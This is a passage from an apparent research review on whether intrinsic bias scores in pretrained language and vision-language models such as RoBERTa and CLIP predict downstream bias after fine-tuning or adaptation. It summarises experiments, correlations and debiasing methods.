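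Kaneko and colleagues also tracked bias in two of the models and their debiased versions over 5,500 steps of fine-tuning. Downstream bias rose in all of them, which suggests that the models were learning it from the task data. Masculine words outnumbered feminine ones in every dataset, by 1.6 to 1 for sentence similarity, 1.7 to 1 for biographies and 2.5 to 1 for implication. The number of models whose bias had increased after debiasing and fine-tuning rose in the same order. But three datasets would fall into that order by chance one time in six. The datasets also get larger in that order, from 5,700 training examples to almost 393,000, so the effect could come from longer training rather than from the imbalance.

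The most favourable results came from small or unusual samples. Delobelle and colleagues fine-tuned five models to predict occupations from biographies. Some intrinsic measures correlated strongly with the gap in true positive rates, especially a version of WEAT that uses the target word's embedding instead of the whole sentence's. CrowS-Pairs correlated less strongly. With only five models, even a strong correlation can easily arise by chance.

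Their tests of templates help explain why the results vary so much. They computed association scores for 20 random sets of ten occupations, using several templates that supposedly add no meaning. If the templates were equivalent, they would rank the 20 sets in the same order. Instead, many correlations between templates were weak, and the correlation between "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" was slightly negative. If rearranging three words can change the ranking this much, the score is very unreliable and couldn't correlate strongly with any downstream measure, even if bias transferred perfectly.

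Orgad and Belinkov showed that the choice of test sentences can nearly eliminate the correlation between intrinsic and downstream bias scores. They examined models fine-tuned to predict occupations, some of them on biographies balanced by gender or stripped of words like "she". Their intrinsic score measured how easily a probe could extract gender from the representation. Their downstream score was a sufficiency gap, which compares how often a prediction such as "nurse" is correct for women and for men. The $r^2$ between the two scores was 0.567 when they computed the intrinsic score on the biographies, but 0.025 when they used WinoBias sentences instead.

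The higher figure is little help to an upstream auditor because the models had already been fine-tuned, so the probe measured the adapted encoder, not the shared one. The probe also needed the task's own data, which a provider usually won't have. The downstream measure was also sensitive to the makeup of the test set. For one model, the sufficiency gap was 1.94 on the original test biographies, 0.74 when the researchers balanced the genders by repeating some biographies, and 9.15 when they balanced them by removing some. The share of "nurse" predictions that are correct depends on how many nurses are in the test set, so a change in the mix of people can be mistaken for a change in the model.

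### Writing about a group and writing by it

Better measurement would not make upstream and downstream scores agree if the properties they measure were unrelated. In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argue that researchers had confused how a model represents words *about* a group with how well it works *for* members of that group. By their definition, testing whether a hate-speech detector is fair to women means comparing its accuracy on tweets written by women and by men, not measuring its accuracy on tweets about women.

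Their thought experiment has four groups of people, from the north, east, west and south, and a model that labels each word they write as positive, negative or neutral. Southerners use "northern" as an insult a quarter of the time, and northerners never use the word. The model therefore associates "northern" with negative sentiment. Suppose someone removes this association, so that the model guesses at random among the three labels for that word. Accuracy then falls from 100% to about 83% for southerners and doesn't change for northerners, the group the removal was meant to help.

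The repair would have helped northerners only if they used the word themselves and used it differently from everyone else. Cabello and colleagues call this the in-group affinity assumption and report little support for it in the social sciences. Gaps can also arise without any stereotype. People with dyslexia spell in more varied ways, so a model may serve them worse even if its training data include plenty of their writing. When Cabello and colleagues compared three association scores with performance gaps across widely used language models, they found no correlation.

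The thought experiment proves that association and error gaps can be independent, but how independent they are in practice depends on the application. Applicants write résumés about themselves. A woman's résumé may mention a women's college or a women's football team, so an association with those words could affect her directly. The same applies when a toxicity filter processes "I am a Muslim". The argument for independence is much stronger for a product like a spelling checker, whose users rarely write about their own group.

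### Chat models and realistic tasks

The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic bias became harder to draw once people started using language models without fine-tuning them. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) point out that an auditor can read the probability of "he" after "The accountant is" directly from the model, which looks intrinsic, or generate the sentence thousands of times and count how often "he" follows, which looks extrinsic. Both procedures give the same number. Lum and colleagues therefore contrast short, artificial "trick tests" with evaluations based on realistic use and tangible effects, which they call RUTEd.

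They tested seven models trained to follow instructions, three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM. The realistic tasks were to write bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do a certain job, profiles of imaginary users, and exercises for people learning English. They computed three scores across 40 occupations. Neutrality is the average distance from an even split between male and female characters, skew is the average excess of male characters, and the stereotype score is the average excess of characters whose gender matches the stereotype for the job. A model that made every mechanic a man and every nurse a woman would have the worst possible neutrality and stereotype scores but no skew.

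The middle-sized Llama 2 model was the least biased of its family on all three scores in the trick tests. On the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in two of the nine combinations of score and task, while a model chosen at random from the three would average three. Seven models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship between trick-test and realistic-task results, but the trick tests would not have helped anyone choose a less biased model.

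The realistic tasks also gave results that conflicted with each other, so the findings only partly support downstream auditing. A model that wrote balanced bedtime stories did not reliably write balanced user profiles. Lum and colleagues conclude that each use needs its own evaluation, which would be expensive for a model with thousands of uses.

Current models show a similar gap between their associations and their decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with Chilean surnames, some linked to the country's elite. To measure association, the study gave each model only a surname and asked it to distribute 100 points among universities and schools of different status. To measure decisions, the study had each model score 192 invented candidates for university places, jobs,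 research fellowships and legal aid, changing only the name.

Seven of the eight models gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than common ones, and all eight gave them more than rare surnames with no elite link, so rarity alone doesn't explain the effect. The surnames hardly changed the models' decisions. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the largest association, 62.1 points, but the difference in its candidates' scores was −0.01 points. For five models, the effect on decisions was demonstrably smaller than the preset threshold of a tenth of a standard deviation. The correlation between association and decision effect was 0.201 across models and 0.065 across 80 combinations of model and surname pair.

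The correlation across models is the least informative of these results. With eight models, a value of 0.201 is compatible with anything from about −0.59 to 0.79, and almost none of the models favoured elite names, so there was little variation to predict. The small effects on decisions are better evidence, because they show directly that a strong association in a model can have little effect on its decisions. But Abdullah X measured association through the models' answers, not their internal representations, so the result doesn't show whether an embedding test would have predicted decisions better. The candidates were also synthetic, with clear evidence of merit, and names might matter more in messier files.

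### A score that does predict outputs

The best recent case for upstream measurement is the Relative Probability Association Metric. Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, argue that earlier scores failed because they used absolute probabilities. Their method gives a language model the words "These words are associated:", followed by a target word and "and". It then reads the model's prediction score $z_i$ for each word on a fixed list and converts these scores to shares:

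$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The sum includes only the words on the list. Suppose that after one target the model gives "love" a probability of 0.02 and "murder" 0.01, and after another it gives them 0.002 and 0.0005. As a share of the two words' total, "love" gets 67% after the first target and 80% after the second, so the second is more pleasant. Subtracting the raw probabilities would rank the first higher, with a difference of 0.01 against 0.0015, mostly because both words are more likely after it. On GPT-2, the correlation with people's ratings of 399 words was 0.85 with this correction and 0.02 without it, using the better of two templates.

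RPAM detected all ten of the original WEAT associations in each of the three main models tested, but people hold all ten associations, so the tests can't show how often the method would report a bias that isn't there. The claim of predictive validity depends on a separate experiment, in which Hodel and colleagues compared RPAM with the models' outputs. One model rated words for pleasantness from 1 to 5, and two classified phrases from film reviews as positive or negative. The table also shows how well human ratings of the same words and phrases matched the models' outputs.

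| Model and task | Measure of agreement | RPAM | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, 398 words | Rank correlation | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B, film reviews | F1 score (0.5 is chance) | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews | F1 score (0.5 is chance) | 0.92 | 0.92 |

RPAM clearly contains information about what these models will output, so upstream scores are not always meaningless. But human ratings predicted the outputs at least as well in every case. For example, a 1986 list of students' ratings predicted whether Mistral would call a word pleasant better than the model's own probabilities did.

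Earlier scores failed when Cao, Kaneko and their colleagues tested whether they could identify which *models* would be more biased. Hodel and colleagues instead tested whether a score could identify which *words* a single model would rate more highly. A score can rank words well and still fail to rank models. If every model rates "rainbow" above "murder", RPAM can predict this perfectly in all of them without indicating which would treat women's résumés worst.

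Most of the words and phrases had nothing to do with social groups, and pleasantness varies far more between rainbows and murders than between two lists of names. A method that separates the extremes may not be precise enough for the small differences that matter in a bias audit. The experiment also didn't measure differences in error between groups. In each comparison, the score and the output came from the same model, so the experiment didn't test whether a bias survives adaptation. Even for the fine-tuned GPT-2, the researchers computed RPAM after fine-tuning.

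To test whether RPAM avoids the earlier failures, someone would have to compute it for social groups in several dozen pretrained models, adapt each model to a task, and compare the scores with the resulting gaps between groups. Until then, RPAM's most plausible use is within a single model whose probabilities an auditor can inspect. The auditor could use it to choose which names or descriptions to test first in the finished product.

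## Comparing upstream and downstream scores in vision-language models

Vision-language models handle images and text together. Developers use them both without adaptation and as parts of larger systems, so researchers can test whether an upstream bias score predicts downstream bias in each kind of use. Most have worked with CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021.

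### How CLIP works

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce embeddings of the same length. OpenAI trained them on 400 million web images with their captions. In a batch of captioned images, let $u_i$ be the embedding of image $i$ and $v_j$ the embedding of caption $j$. The model's probability that caption $j$ belongs to image $i$ is

$$p(j\mid i)=\frac{e^{\cos(u_i,v_j)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(u_i,v_k)/\tau}}$$

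Training adjusts both encoders to raise the probability of the true caption for each image and of the true image for each caption. The constant $\tau$ is small, so slight differences in cosine change these probabilities a lot. If $\tau$ is 0.01 and an image has a cosine of 0.30 with one caption and 0.25 with the only other one, the first caption gets a probability of 99.3%.

Developers can use CLIP on a new task without training it further, which is called zero-shot use. To sort photographs by occupation, a developer encodes phrases such as "a photo of a doctor" and gives each photograph the label with the closest embedding. Image search similarly ranks pictures by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the query's. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, a small version of CLIP labels 63.2% of images correctly zero-shot, and a larger version labels 76.2% correctly.

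CLIP's image encoder can also process images for a language model. A connector, a small trained network, converts the encoder's output into input the language model accepts. The combined system can then describe a photograph or answer questions about it. It doesn't need CLIP's text encoder, and it doesn't choose its answers by cosine similarity.

### Zero-shot retrieval

The strongest correlations between upstream and downstream scores come from zero-shot use. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, tested two sizes of CLIP, plus BLIP-2, a later model from Salesforce. They took portraits of people who had stated their own race and gender, blended pairs from the same group to get more faces, and sampled 1,000 faces for each of six groups: Asian, Black and White men and women.

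In one experiment, researchers gave each face an intrinsic score based on its cosines with 25 very pleasant and 25 very unpleasant words. The score is WEAT's association score $s(w,A,B)$ divided by the standard deviation of the 50 cosines. For each face, the model then retrieved the 500 closest of 20,000 sentences such as "This is the word happy", and the researchers averaged people's pleasantness ratings of the words in those sentences. Within each group, they correlated the intrinsic scores with these averages across the 1,000 faces using Spearman's $\rho$, which is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks. Three other experiments changed what the model searched for and what it retrieved.

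| Query | Items retrieved | Downstream measure | Average $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Sentences containing rated words | Average pleasantness | 0.81 |
| Phrases naming a group | Pictures of people, animals, objects and scenes | Average pleasantness | 0.78 |
| Pictures of people, animals, objects and scenes | Phrases naming a group | Share naming that group | 0.91 |
| Sentences containing rated words | Faces | Share of faces from that group | 0.78 |

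Ghate and colleagues report an average of 0.83 over 114 analyses, but 42 of these were baseline checks, such as whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words.

The correlations are high partly because a face's intrinsic score and its search results both come from cosines between the same face and words from the same list. A face close to the 25 most unpleasant words will therefore usually retrieve other unpleasant ones. Ghate and colleagues reply that the relationship isn't trivial because it varies between groups. When BLIP-2 retrieved pictures for phrases, the correlation was 0.86 for White women but 0.51 for Asian men and 0.53 for Black men. This shows that a score based on a few extreme examples summarises some groups' results better than others', but the two measures still overlap.

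A correlation within a group also can't show that the model treats groups differently. Even if CLIP treated Black and White women's faces the same way, some faces in each group would look gloomier than others, and CLIP would retrieve gloomier words for them. The evidence of a group difference is the intrinsic scores, which were on average most negative for Black women and most positive for Asian women.

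This overlap is useful to an auditor of a search product. The product ranks results by cosine similarity, as in the imaginary university directory of Bolukbasi and colleagues, so running real queries through the shared encoder serves as both an upstream and a downstream audit, provided that the firm hasn't altered the encoder and doesn't re-rank the results.

### From training data to the encoder

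CLIP's associations seem to depend more on its training data than on its design. In their survey of 131 CLIP models, Ghate and colleagues regressed 3,406 association-test effect sizes on each model's training dataset, architecture and size. Their baseline was CC12M, a collection of captioned images whose makers had replaced people's names with a generic "person" token. Effect sizes were 0.61 higher for models trained on DFN, a collection filtered for quality by a neural network, and between 0.31 and 0.40 higher for most other large collections. Architecture, number of parameters and amount of data had no significant effect. The datasets differ in many ways, so the regression can't show which feature matters.

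The "downstream performance" in the survey's full title is accuracy on 35 image classification and retrieval tasks. It does not measure downstream bias, because the survey does not compare accuracy between groups. Bias scores correlated most strongly with this accuracy for harmless associations, at 0.71 to 0.82 for instruments and weapons and 0.44 to 0.69 for flowers and insects. This may be because models that recognise more things have also learned more about what people find pleasant. For race, the only significant positive correlation was 0.35, in the tests that used images alone, and for gender two correlations were negative. These correlations do not show that encoders with higher bias scores make more unequal errors.

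Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, examined the training images directly. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images used to train several open versions of CLIP. They used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender and race of almost 200 million people in the collection. About 42% appeared to be men and 35% women, with the rest unclear or mixed. In images whose captions contained a crime word, the share of men was 57% higher than in the collection as a whole, the share of Black people was 51% higher, the share of Middle Eastern people was 206% higher, and the share of White people was 22% lower.

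They then took 2,261 words for social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they compared the share of women in the matching training images with how much closer CLIP placed the word to pictures of women than to pictures of men. The correlation was between 0.75 and 0.84, depending on which pictures represented women and men, so a linear fit explained 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's gender associations. For Stable Diffusion, which learned from a similar collection, the share of women in generated pictures had a correlation of 0.80 with the share in the training data. The results for race were inconclusive because too few images paired the words with people who weren't White.

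This is good evidence that CLIP's gender associations follow its data, though the classifier that labelled the people was a fine-tuned model related to CLIP. It sometimes labelled a mostly hidden person's gender based on their clothes, so it may share some of CLIP's stereotypes and inflate the correlation. The effect is probably modest, since two people checked 648 images and found no case in which the classifier mislabelled a man as a woman or a woman as a man. As with RPAM, the correlation is measured across words within one model, so an auditor can't use it to predict which of several CLIP models will produce the most biased system.

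### CLIP joined to a language model

Upstream scores predict downstream scores much less well when developers train a model further. In *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023) studied three older model families, LXMERT, ALBEF and BLIP. They measured how much each model exaggerated the gender associations in its data after pretraining and again after fine-tuning, and found that the two measurements were unrelated.

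Cabello and colleagues also pretrained the models further, with more and more captions saying "person" instead of "woman" or "man". This had no consistent effect on how much the fine-tuned models exaggerated gender associations, but for most of the models it narrowed the accuracy gaps between gender groups in question answering and retrieval. Changing a pretrained model can therefore reduce one kind of downstream bias without reducing another. But most of the results came from single training runs, and they warn that such gaps often fluctuate between runs.

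Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested CLIP as part of larger systems. From 29 CLIP models, they chose ten with similar general accuracy (between 60% and 65%) but different levels of bias, so that differences in ability would not obscure the comparison. They connected each one to Phi-3, a language model from Microsoft, through a two-layer connector. They trained only the connector, keeping CLIP and Phi-3 frozen, and used the same images, captions and questions for all ten systems.

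One upstream measure was how unevenly CLIP found the right caption for images of different groups. The researchers converted the groups' success rates into shares $p_a$ that add up to 1, then computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal shares:

$$\sum_a p_a\log\frac{p_a}{1/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of groups. If CLIP finds the right caption for 80% of images of men and 60% of images of women, the score is about 0.010. The other upstream measure, MaxSkew, takes the 1,000 faces closest to a phrase such as "a smart person" and finds the most over-represented group. If 70% of them are men and the whole pool is half men, the skew is $\log(0.7/0.5)$, or about 0.34.

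Downstream, Ramos and colleagues measured gaps in answer accuracy and caption quality, and how strongly the answers and captions reflected the gender or skin tone of the people shown. Pairing the upstream and downstream measures gave 28 rank correlations, none significant. The strongest was 0.61 ($p=0.06$), between CLIP's bias by ethnicity and the larger system's bias by skin tone.

Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. With a sample that small, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the test would miss a true correlation of 0.6 more than half the time. Twenty-eight tests of unrelated quantities would produce one or two correlations as strong as 0.61 by chance, so that result does not suggest a hidden effect. If the true correlations had been around 0.8, most of the 28 should have reached significance. The experiment is therefore evidence against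 a strong and general link between the scores of these CLIP models and the bias of systems built on them.

The divergence score is the same whichever group does better, so Ramos and colleagues also checked the direction of the gaps. When a CLIP model did better on lighter-skinned people, the system built on it did not reliably answer questions about them more accurately.

Their upstream scores also depended heavily on which photographs they used. They sorted 4,614 photographs of people into clusters and ranked all 29 CLIP models by gender bias within each cluster. The ranking on watermarked photographs correlated at 0.59 with the ranking on the whole collection, but the correlation was −0.01 for sports and −0.12 for guitars. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall was the most biased on photographs of guitars. Some clusters may have had little more than 100 photographs, so some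 of the differences between rankings may be noise. An auditor can reduce the noise by using more photographs, but still has to choose ones that resemble what the product will receive.

### Convergence, and what it leaves open

Ramos and colleagues attribute the missing correlations to convergence. All ten connectors learned from the same data to turn images into input for the same frozen Phi-3, so they should end up representing images in much the same way. Differences between the original CLIP models, including differences in bias, would then fade, and the remaining variation downstream would be mostly noise. Wang and Russakovsky had reported similar behaviour in fine-tuned image classifiers.

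To test this, the researchers computed the cosine between every pair of images in each model's space, then compared the resulting lists across models. The average similarity between two models' lists rose from 0.940 for the original CLIP embeddings to 0.994 for the connectors' outputs, and the standard deviation fell from 0.017 to 0.003. The gap between the average and perfect agreement shrank tenfold, which is strong evidence that the spaces became more alike overall.

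Agreement between two image spaces is weaker evidence about bias, because gender may account for only a small part of how a space arranges images. Removing the gender direction from word embeddings left most distances almost unchanged, and two image spaces could likewise agree at 0.994 and still represent women differently.

Convergence also makes systems similar without making them fair. If all ten CLIP models had the same bias, it could pass into all ten systems, and comparing the systems would not reveal it. This could well have happened here, because the 29 models Ramos and colleagues started with were all trained on subsets of one web collection, LAION-5B, and in the survey of 131 models, the choice of dataset affected intrinsic bias more than anything else. Repeating the experiment with CLIP models trained on very different collections would be a better test.

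The high correlations in retrieval and the weak ones in Ramos and colleagues' systems are compatible. In zero-shot use, the output is computed from the same cosines that an auditor measures, whereas a connector can change every one of them. Suppose two images have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.6. If the connector divides the first number by ten, they become (0.1, 0) and (0.06, 0.8), and the cosine falls to about 0.07. The first number still carries the same information, but an auditor can't tell from the original cosine whether the language model will amplify it again or ignore it.

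The retrieval experiments, like the RPAM experiment, ranked items within one model, while Ramos and colleagues ranked models against each other. That is another reason the results could differ, even if nobody trained a connector.

Developers don't always freeze CLIP when they build a vision-language model. *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026), a study of how image-reading language models over-rely on text, reports that freezing the image encoder while training LLaVA-NeXT notably reduced the model's general performance. LLaVA-NeXT's developers trained the encoder too, so an audit of the original encoder would not cover theirs.

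### What passes through the connector, and what it adds

Even if CLIP's bias score doesn't predict a system's bias, the image encoder's information about gender may still affect the system's answers. An, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* by editing the image encoder's output in finished systems. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a long list of features, few of them active at once. They found features that were active for almost all faces of one gender but not the other, set them to zero, and blended the result with the original embedding.

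Before the edit, LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP as its image encoder, answered "yes" at significantly different rates for men and women on 62% of prompts about jobs, skills and character. The edit cut this share to 50% without lowering the model's score on a general test. In InternVL2, the same measure fell by 40% to 50%.

The edit may have worked partly by making the image embedding less precise rather than by removing gender. When An and colleagues tested CLIP alone in image search, switching off the gender features reduced gender skew to 13.9 on their scale, but switching off random features reduced it to 14.1. Switching off the age or race features had a much clearer effect on the corresponding bias. The edit shows that changing the encoder's output can make a finished system's answers more equal, but not how much of the original gap came from the encoder's gender features.

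Attempts to locate the bias more precisely have produced different results for different models. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) reports that debiasing only the image encoder eliminated CLIP's gender gap on one test, while debiasing only the text side nearly eliminated the gap in Google's PaliGemma 2. In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) swapped internal activations in several systems and found that gendered answers were usually most sensitive to changes in the language layers. But their experiment changed "male" to "female" in the question and left the image alone, which favours the language side. A layer's sensitivity also poorly predicted whether weakening that layer would reduce bias.

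The trained parts of a vision-language model can introduce bias that tests of its frozen parts would miss. SteerViT is an image encoder that highlights whatever a written prompt names. Its developers froze its image and text encoders and trained only the layers linking them and a small output layer. In *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*, Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (2026) tested it on grids of four people who differed only in race or gender. Given four women of different races and the prompt "the man", SteerViT picked the Black woman 75.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It also picked the Black person 9.2 percentage points more often for crime words than for occupation words.

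Tests of the frozen parts would have given little warning of the bias. With the added layers switched off, the image encoder favoured neither men nor Black women. An association test on the text encoder found crime words no closer to "Black" than occupation words ($d=-0.04$). The image encoder does represent race and gender, which the added layers could use, but a probe that detected this could not have predicted that those layers would link crime to Black people.

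On 1,026 real photographs, the crime effect shrank to 2.6 points but was still statistically significant. Azizi and colleagues found both race effects in all seven released versions of SteerViT, which use several image encoders. The share of Black women picked as "the man" ranged from 46.8% to 75.6% across versions, so the choice of encoder may still affect how much bias the added layers produce.

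## Experiments that alter the pretrained model before fine-tuning

Upstream and downstream bias can correlate just because the pretraining text and the task data come from the same culture. Altering the encoder while keeping the task data fixed rules out this explanation, because the alteration is independent of the task data.

Altering the pretrained model can also damage abilities unrelated to bias, so the results are hard to interpret without also measuring the system's accuracy. If the task data would produce the same bias on their own, altering the encoder won't change the system's bias, even if the encoder's bias would also have been enough to produce it. A complete test therefore has to alter both the encoder and the task data.

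Researchers ran most of these experiments between 2020 and 2024 on BERT, closely related models, and image classifiers from around the same time. The experiments are now dated because developers have largely moved to much larger models, but a 2025 study repeated the test on newer ones.

### Randomising and debiasing RoBERTa

Steed and colleagues tested their bias transfer hypothesis on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with two tasks. In one, the model predicted a person's occupation from an online biography. They used over 400,000 biographies covering 28 occupations, with the pronouns removed. They measured downstream bias as the true positive rate for people whose biographies had used "she", divided by the rate for those whose biographies had used "he".

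The other task was to flag toxic comments among almost 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Here the measure was how often the system wrongly flagged comments that mentioned one of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim", relative to comments in general. (The formula printed in the paper conditions on toxic comments rather than harmless ones, which looks like a slip.)

The researchers measured bias in the pretrained model using pronoun ranking for the occupations. For the identity terms, they had RoBERTa fill the gap in sentences like "a Muslim person is ___" and measured how negative the 20 most likely words were.

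They then altered RoBERTa before fine-tuning it. In one condition they discarded the pretraining and started from random weights. In others they added random noise to the model's word embeddings. They also applied SentDebias, which removes an embedding's component along a gender direction $v$, with a multiplier $\gamma$ that sets the dose:

$$h'=h-\gamma\,(h\cdot v)\,v$$

At $\gamma=1$, this simply removes the projection. Values above 1 reverse the component's sign, so at $\gamma=50$ a component of 0.6 becomes −29.4. Negative values strengthen the original association.

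The table shows how closely the pattern of bias after each change matched the pattern in the untreated model. A value of 1 means that the biases for different occupations or identity terms kept the same relative sizes.

| Change to RoBERTa | Occupations, upstream | Occupations, downstream | Identity terms, upstream | Identity terms, downstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | −0.08 | 0.93 | −0.21 | 0.64 |
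| Uniform noise | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| SentDebias, $\gamma=50$ | 0.87 | 0.96 | not tested | not tested |

Upstream and downstream patterns changed by different amounts. Starting from random weights eliminated the upstream pattern for occupations but left the downstream one almost intact. Uniform noise disturbed the downstream pattern more than the upstream one.

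The gaps barely shrank after debiasing. At every strength of SentDebias, the system still recognised surgeons described as "he" about 1.3 times as often as those described as "she". The correlation of 0.96 doesn't establish this by itself, because it would also be possible if debiasing had halved every gap, which would leave the pattern unchanged.

The toxicity task was a partial exception. Adding noise to the pretrained model or starting from random weights brought the typical bias modestly closer to zero, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not fall. Part of this change may have come from the classifier getting worse, since its accuracy dropped from 94.3% to 67.4% without pretraining.

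### How much the task data explain

In the untreated model, upstream and downstream bias did correlate, at 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across identity terms. Steed and colleagues attribute this to the shared culture. To check, they fitted a regression to the results for occupations:

$$\log(\text{true positive ratio})=\beta_0+\beta_1 u+\beta_2\pi+\text{controls}$$

Here $u$ is the pronoun-ranking score and $\pi$ is the share of an occupation's biographies that used "she". The controls are the sentence template and the model version.

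Across the pretrained versions, $\beta_2$ was 0.633, so a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of "she" biographies was associated with a rise of 0.0633 in the logarithm, or 6.5% in the ratio. The upstream coefficient, $\beta_1$, was −0.018. Lowering the upstream score by 0.3, as debiasing did for nurses, was associated with a change of only 0.5% in the ratio.

For the untreated model, the pronoun score explained 3% of the variation in the ratio, and adding the share of "she" biographies raised this to 50%. (The 3% is lower than a correlation of 0.43 would suggest because the regression treats each sentence template separately, which adds noise.)

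The same analysis is less convincing for toxic comments. False positives rose 6.3% with each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a term's mentions that were toxic, but they also rose 3.7% with each standard deviation increase in upstream negativity, which is not negligible. In the untreated model, controlling for toxic mentions barely changed the upstream coefficient, which was 0.569 without the control and 0.568 with it. If toxic mentions in the task data were the hidden cause of the correlation, the control should have shrunk the coefficient, so they seem to be an additional influence.

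The regression also shows only a correlation. When Steed and colleagues equalized the numbers of "she" and "he" in each occupation's biographies, the gaps hardly changed, and the new pattern of gaps correlated at 0.94 with the original. A developer should therefore not expect the 6.5% improvement from adding women's biographies. The share of women in an occupation is probably a proxy for something else, such as how people in that occupation write about themselves.

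### Either source can be enough

The experiment with random initial weights is better evidence about the task data than the regression is. A randomly initialized network has learned no stereotypes from pretraining, but after fine-tuning it showed nearly the same pattern of gaps between occupations as the pretrained model did. The biographies alone are therefore enough to produce the pattern. For this task, the result also counts against the weaker version of the hypothesis, that the pretrained model mostly determines the harm.

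The pretrained model may still have bias to contribute. Steed and colleagues tested this on the toxicity task by removing every comment that mentioned an identity term from the training data. The table shows how closely the resulting model's pattern of false positives matched the ordinary model's.

| | Full task data | Comments with identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1 (the model used for comparison) | 0.93 |
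| Not pretrained | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The model stopped treating "gay" as a sign of toxicity only when it started from random weights and the task data never mentioned the word. A pretrained model could still make this association without any mentions in the task data, presumably because it had seen so many pejorative uses on the web. A model that started from random weights acquired the same biases from even a small number of mentions.

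This is the study's best evidence that bias transfers. It matters to the forum building a toxicity filter because, if the moderators' labelled comments rarely mention a group, how the filter treats that group depends largely on the encoder.

A near-replication at the bank Wells Fargo complicates the claim that pretrained models resist changes to the task data. In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) repeated the main experiments on BERT. Altering the encoder once again had little effect, and balancing the biographies had little effect too.

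Baksi and colleagues then looked for other gendered words that remained in the biographies once the pronouns were gone. They found the 75 words closest to "he" and "she" in BERT's embedding space, checked them by hand and deleted them all. The gap shrank for every occupation, even in the pretrained model. Choosing the words by their position along a gender direction in older word embeddings gave similar reductions. They show these reductions only in plots, without significance tests.

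Their title overstates their results. On the toxicity task, deleting comments with identity terms again worked only without pretraining. The downstream fix that did work relied on an upstream measurement, because it needed the shared encoder to identify which words to delete.

### Debiasing that hides and debiasing that lasts

SentDebias may have failed because it is a poor method, not because bias doesn't transfer. *How Far Can It Go?* (Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues, 2023) compared SentDebias with two other methods on BERT and ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT. One method further pretrains the model on text with the genders swapped. The other retrains the model until the embeddings of words like "nurse" are at right angles to those of gendered words.

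None of the three changes to the pretrained model, used alone, significantly reduced the true positive rate gap on biographies or toxic comments. Deleting gendered words and names from the task data, or adding gender-swapped copies of each text, helped more. Swapping genders in both the pretraining text and the task data gave the smallest gaps.

SentDebias had one clear benefit, which was that predictions changed less when the researchers swapped the gendered words in a test biography. But it does this by removing gender from the whole-text representation that the classifier reads, so Tokpo and colleagues doubt that it counts as a purely upstream repair.

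To check what the methods had removed, they also trained a probe to separate the embeddings of words like "she" and "he", then tested it on stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer". After SentDebias, the probe predicted the stereotyped gender in ALBERT almost as accurately as before, but with much less confidence. This drop in confidence offers little protection, since a head can amplify a weak signal.

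This finding led Tokpo and colleagues to object to part of Steed and colleagues' experiment. SentDebias edits a model's output embeddings but not its inner layers, where the link between an occupation and a pronoun forms. The pronoun-ranking score can therefore fall while the stereotype remains. If that happened in RoBERTa, the unchanged gaps after debiasing are weak evidence about transfer. The objection doesn't apply to the experiments with random weights, because those weights contained no stereotype.

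A different kind of mitigation lasted better. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on one labelled task while penalising biased behaviour, discarded the head, and fine-tuned the encoder again on another task with no penalty. For hate speech, they added this term to the training loss:

$$\alpha\sum_{w}\phi(w,x)^2$$

The sum covers the group words in comment $x$, and $\phi(w,x)$ is how much the prediction changes when word $w$ is removed. If removing "Muslim" changes the hate score by 0.4, the penalty is $0.16\alpha$, compared with $0.01\alpha$ for a change of 0.1. The penalty trains the model to judge a comment mostly by its other words.

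The experiments used comments from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. They measured bias on 77,000 template sentences by adding up how far each group's false positive rate was from the overall rate, so lower numbers are better.

| First task, then second task | Second task only | Both, no mitigation | Both, mitigation in the first | Second only, with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
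| Gab, then other Gab comments | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront, then Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab, then Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

When both sets of comments came from Gab, the mitigation clearly carried over to the second task. When they came from different sites, most of the improvement came from the extra training on hate speech rather than the mitigation. In the transfer from Stormfront to Gab, the mitigation contributed 1.8 points, less than the variation between runs. Mitigating bias directly in the second task worked much better in all three cases.

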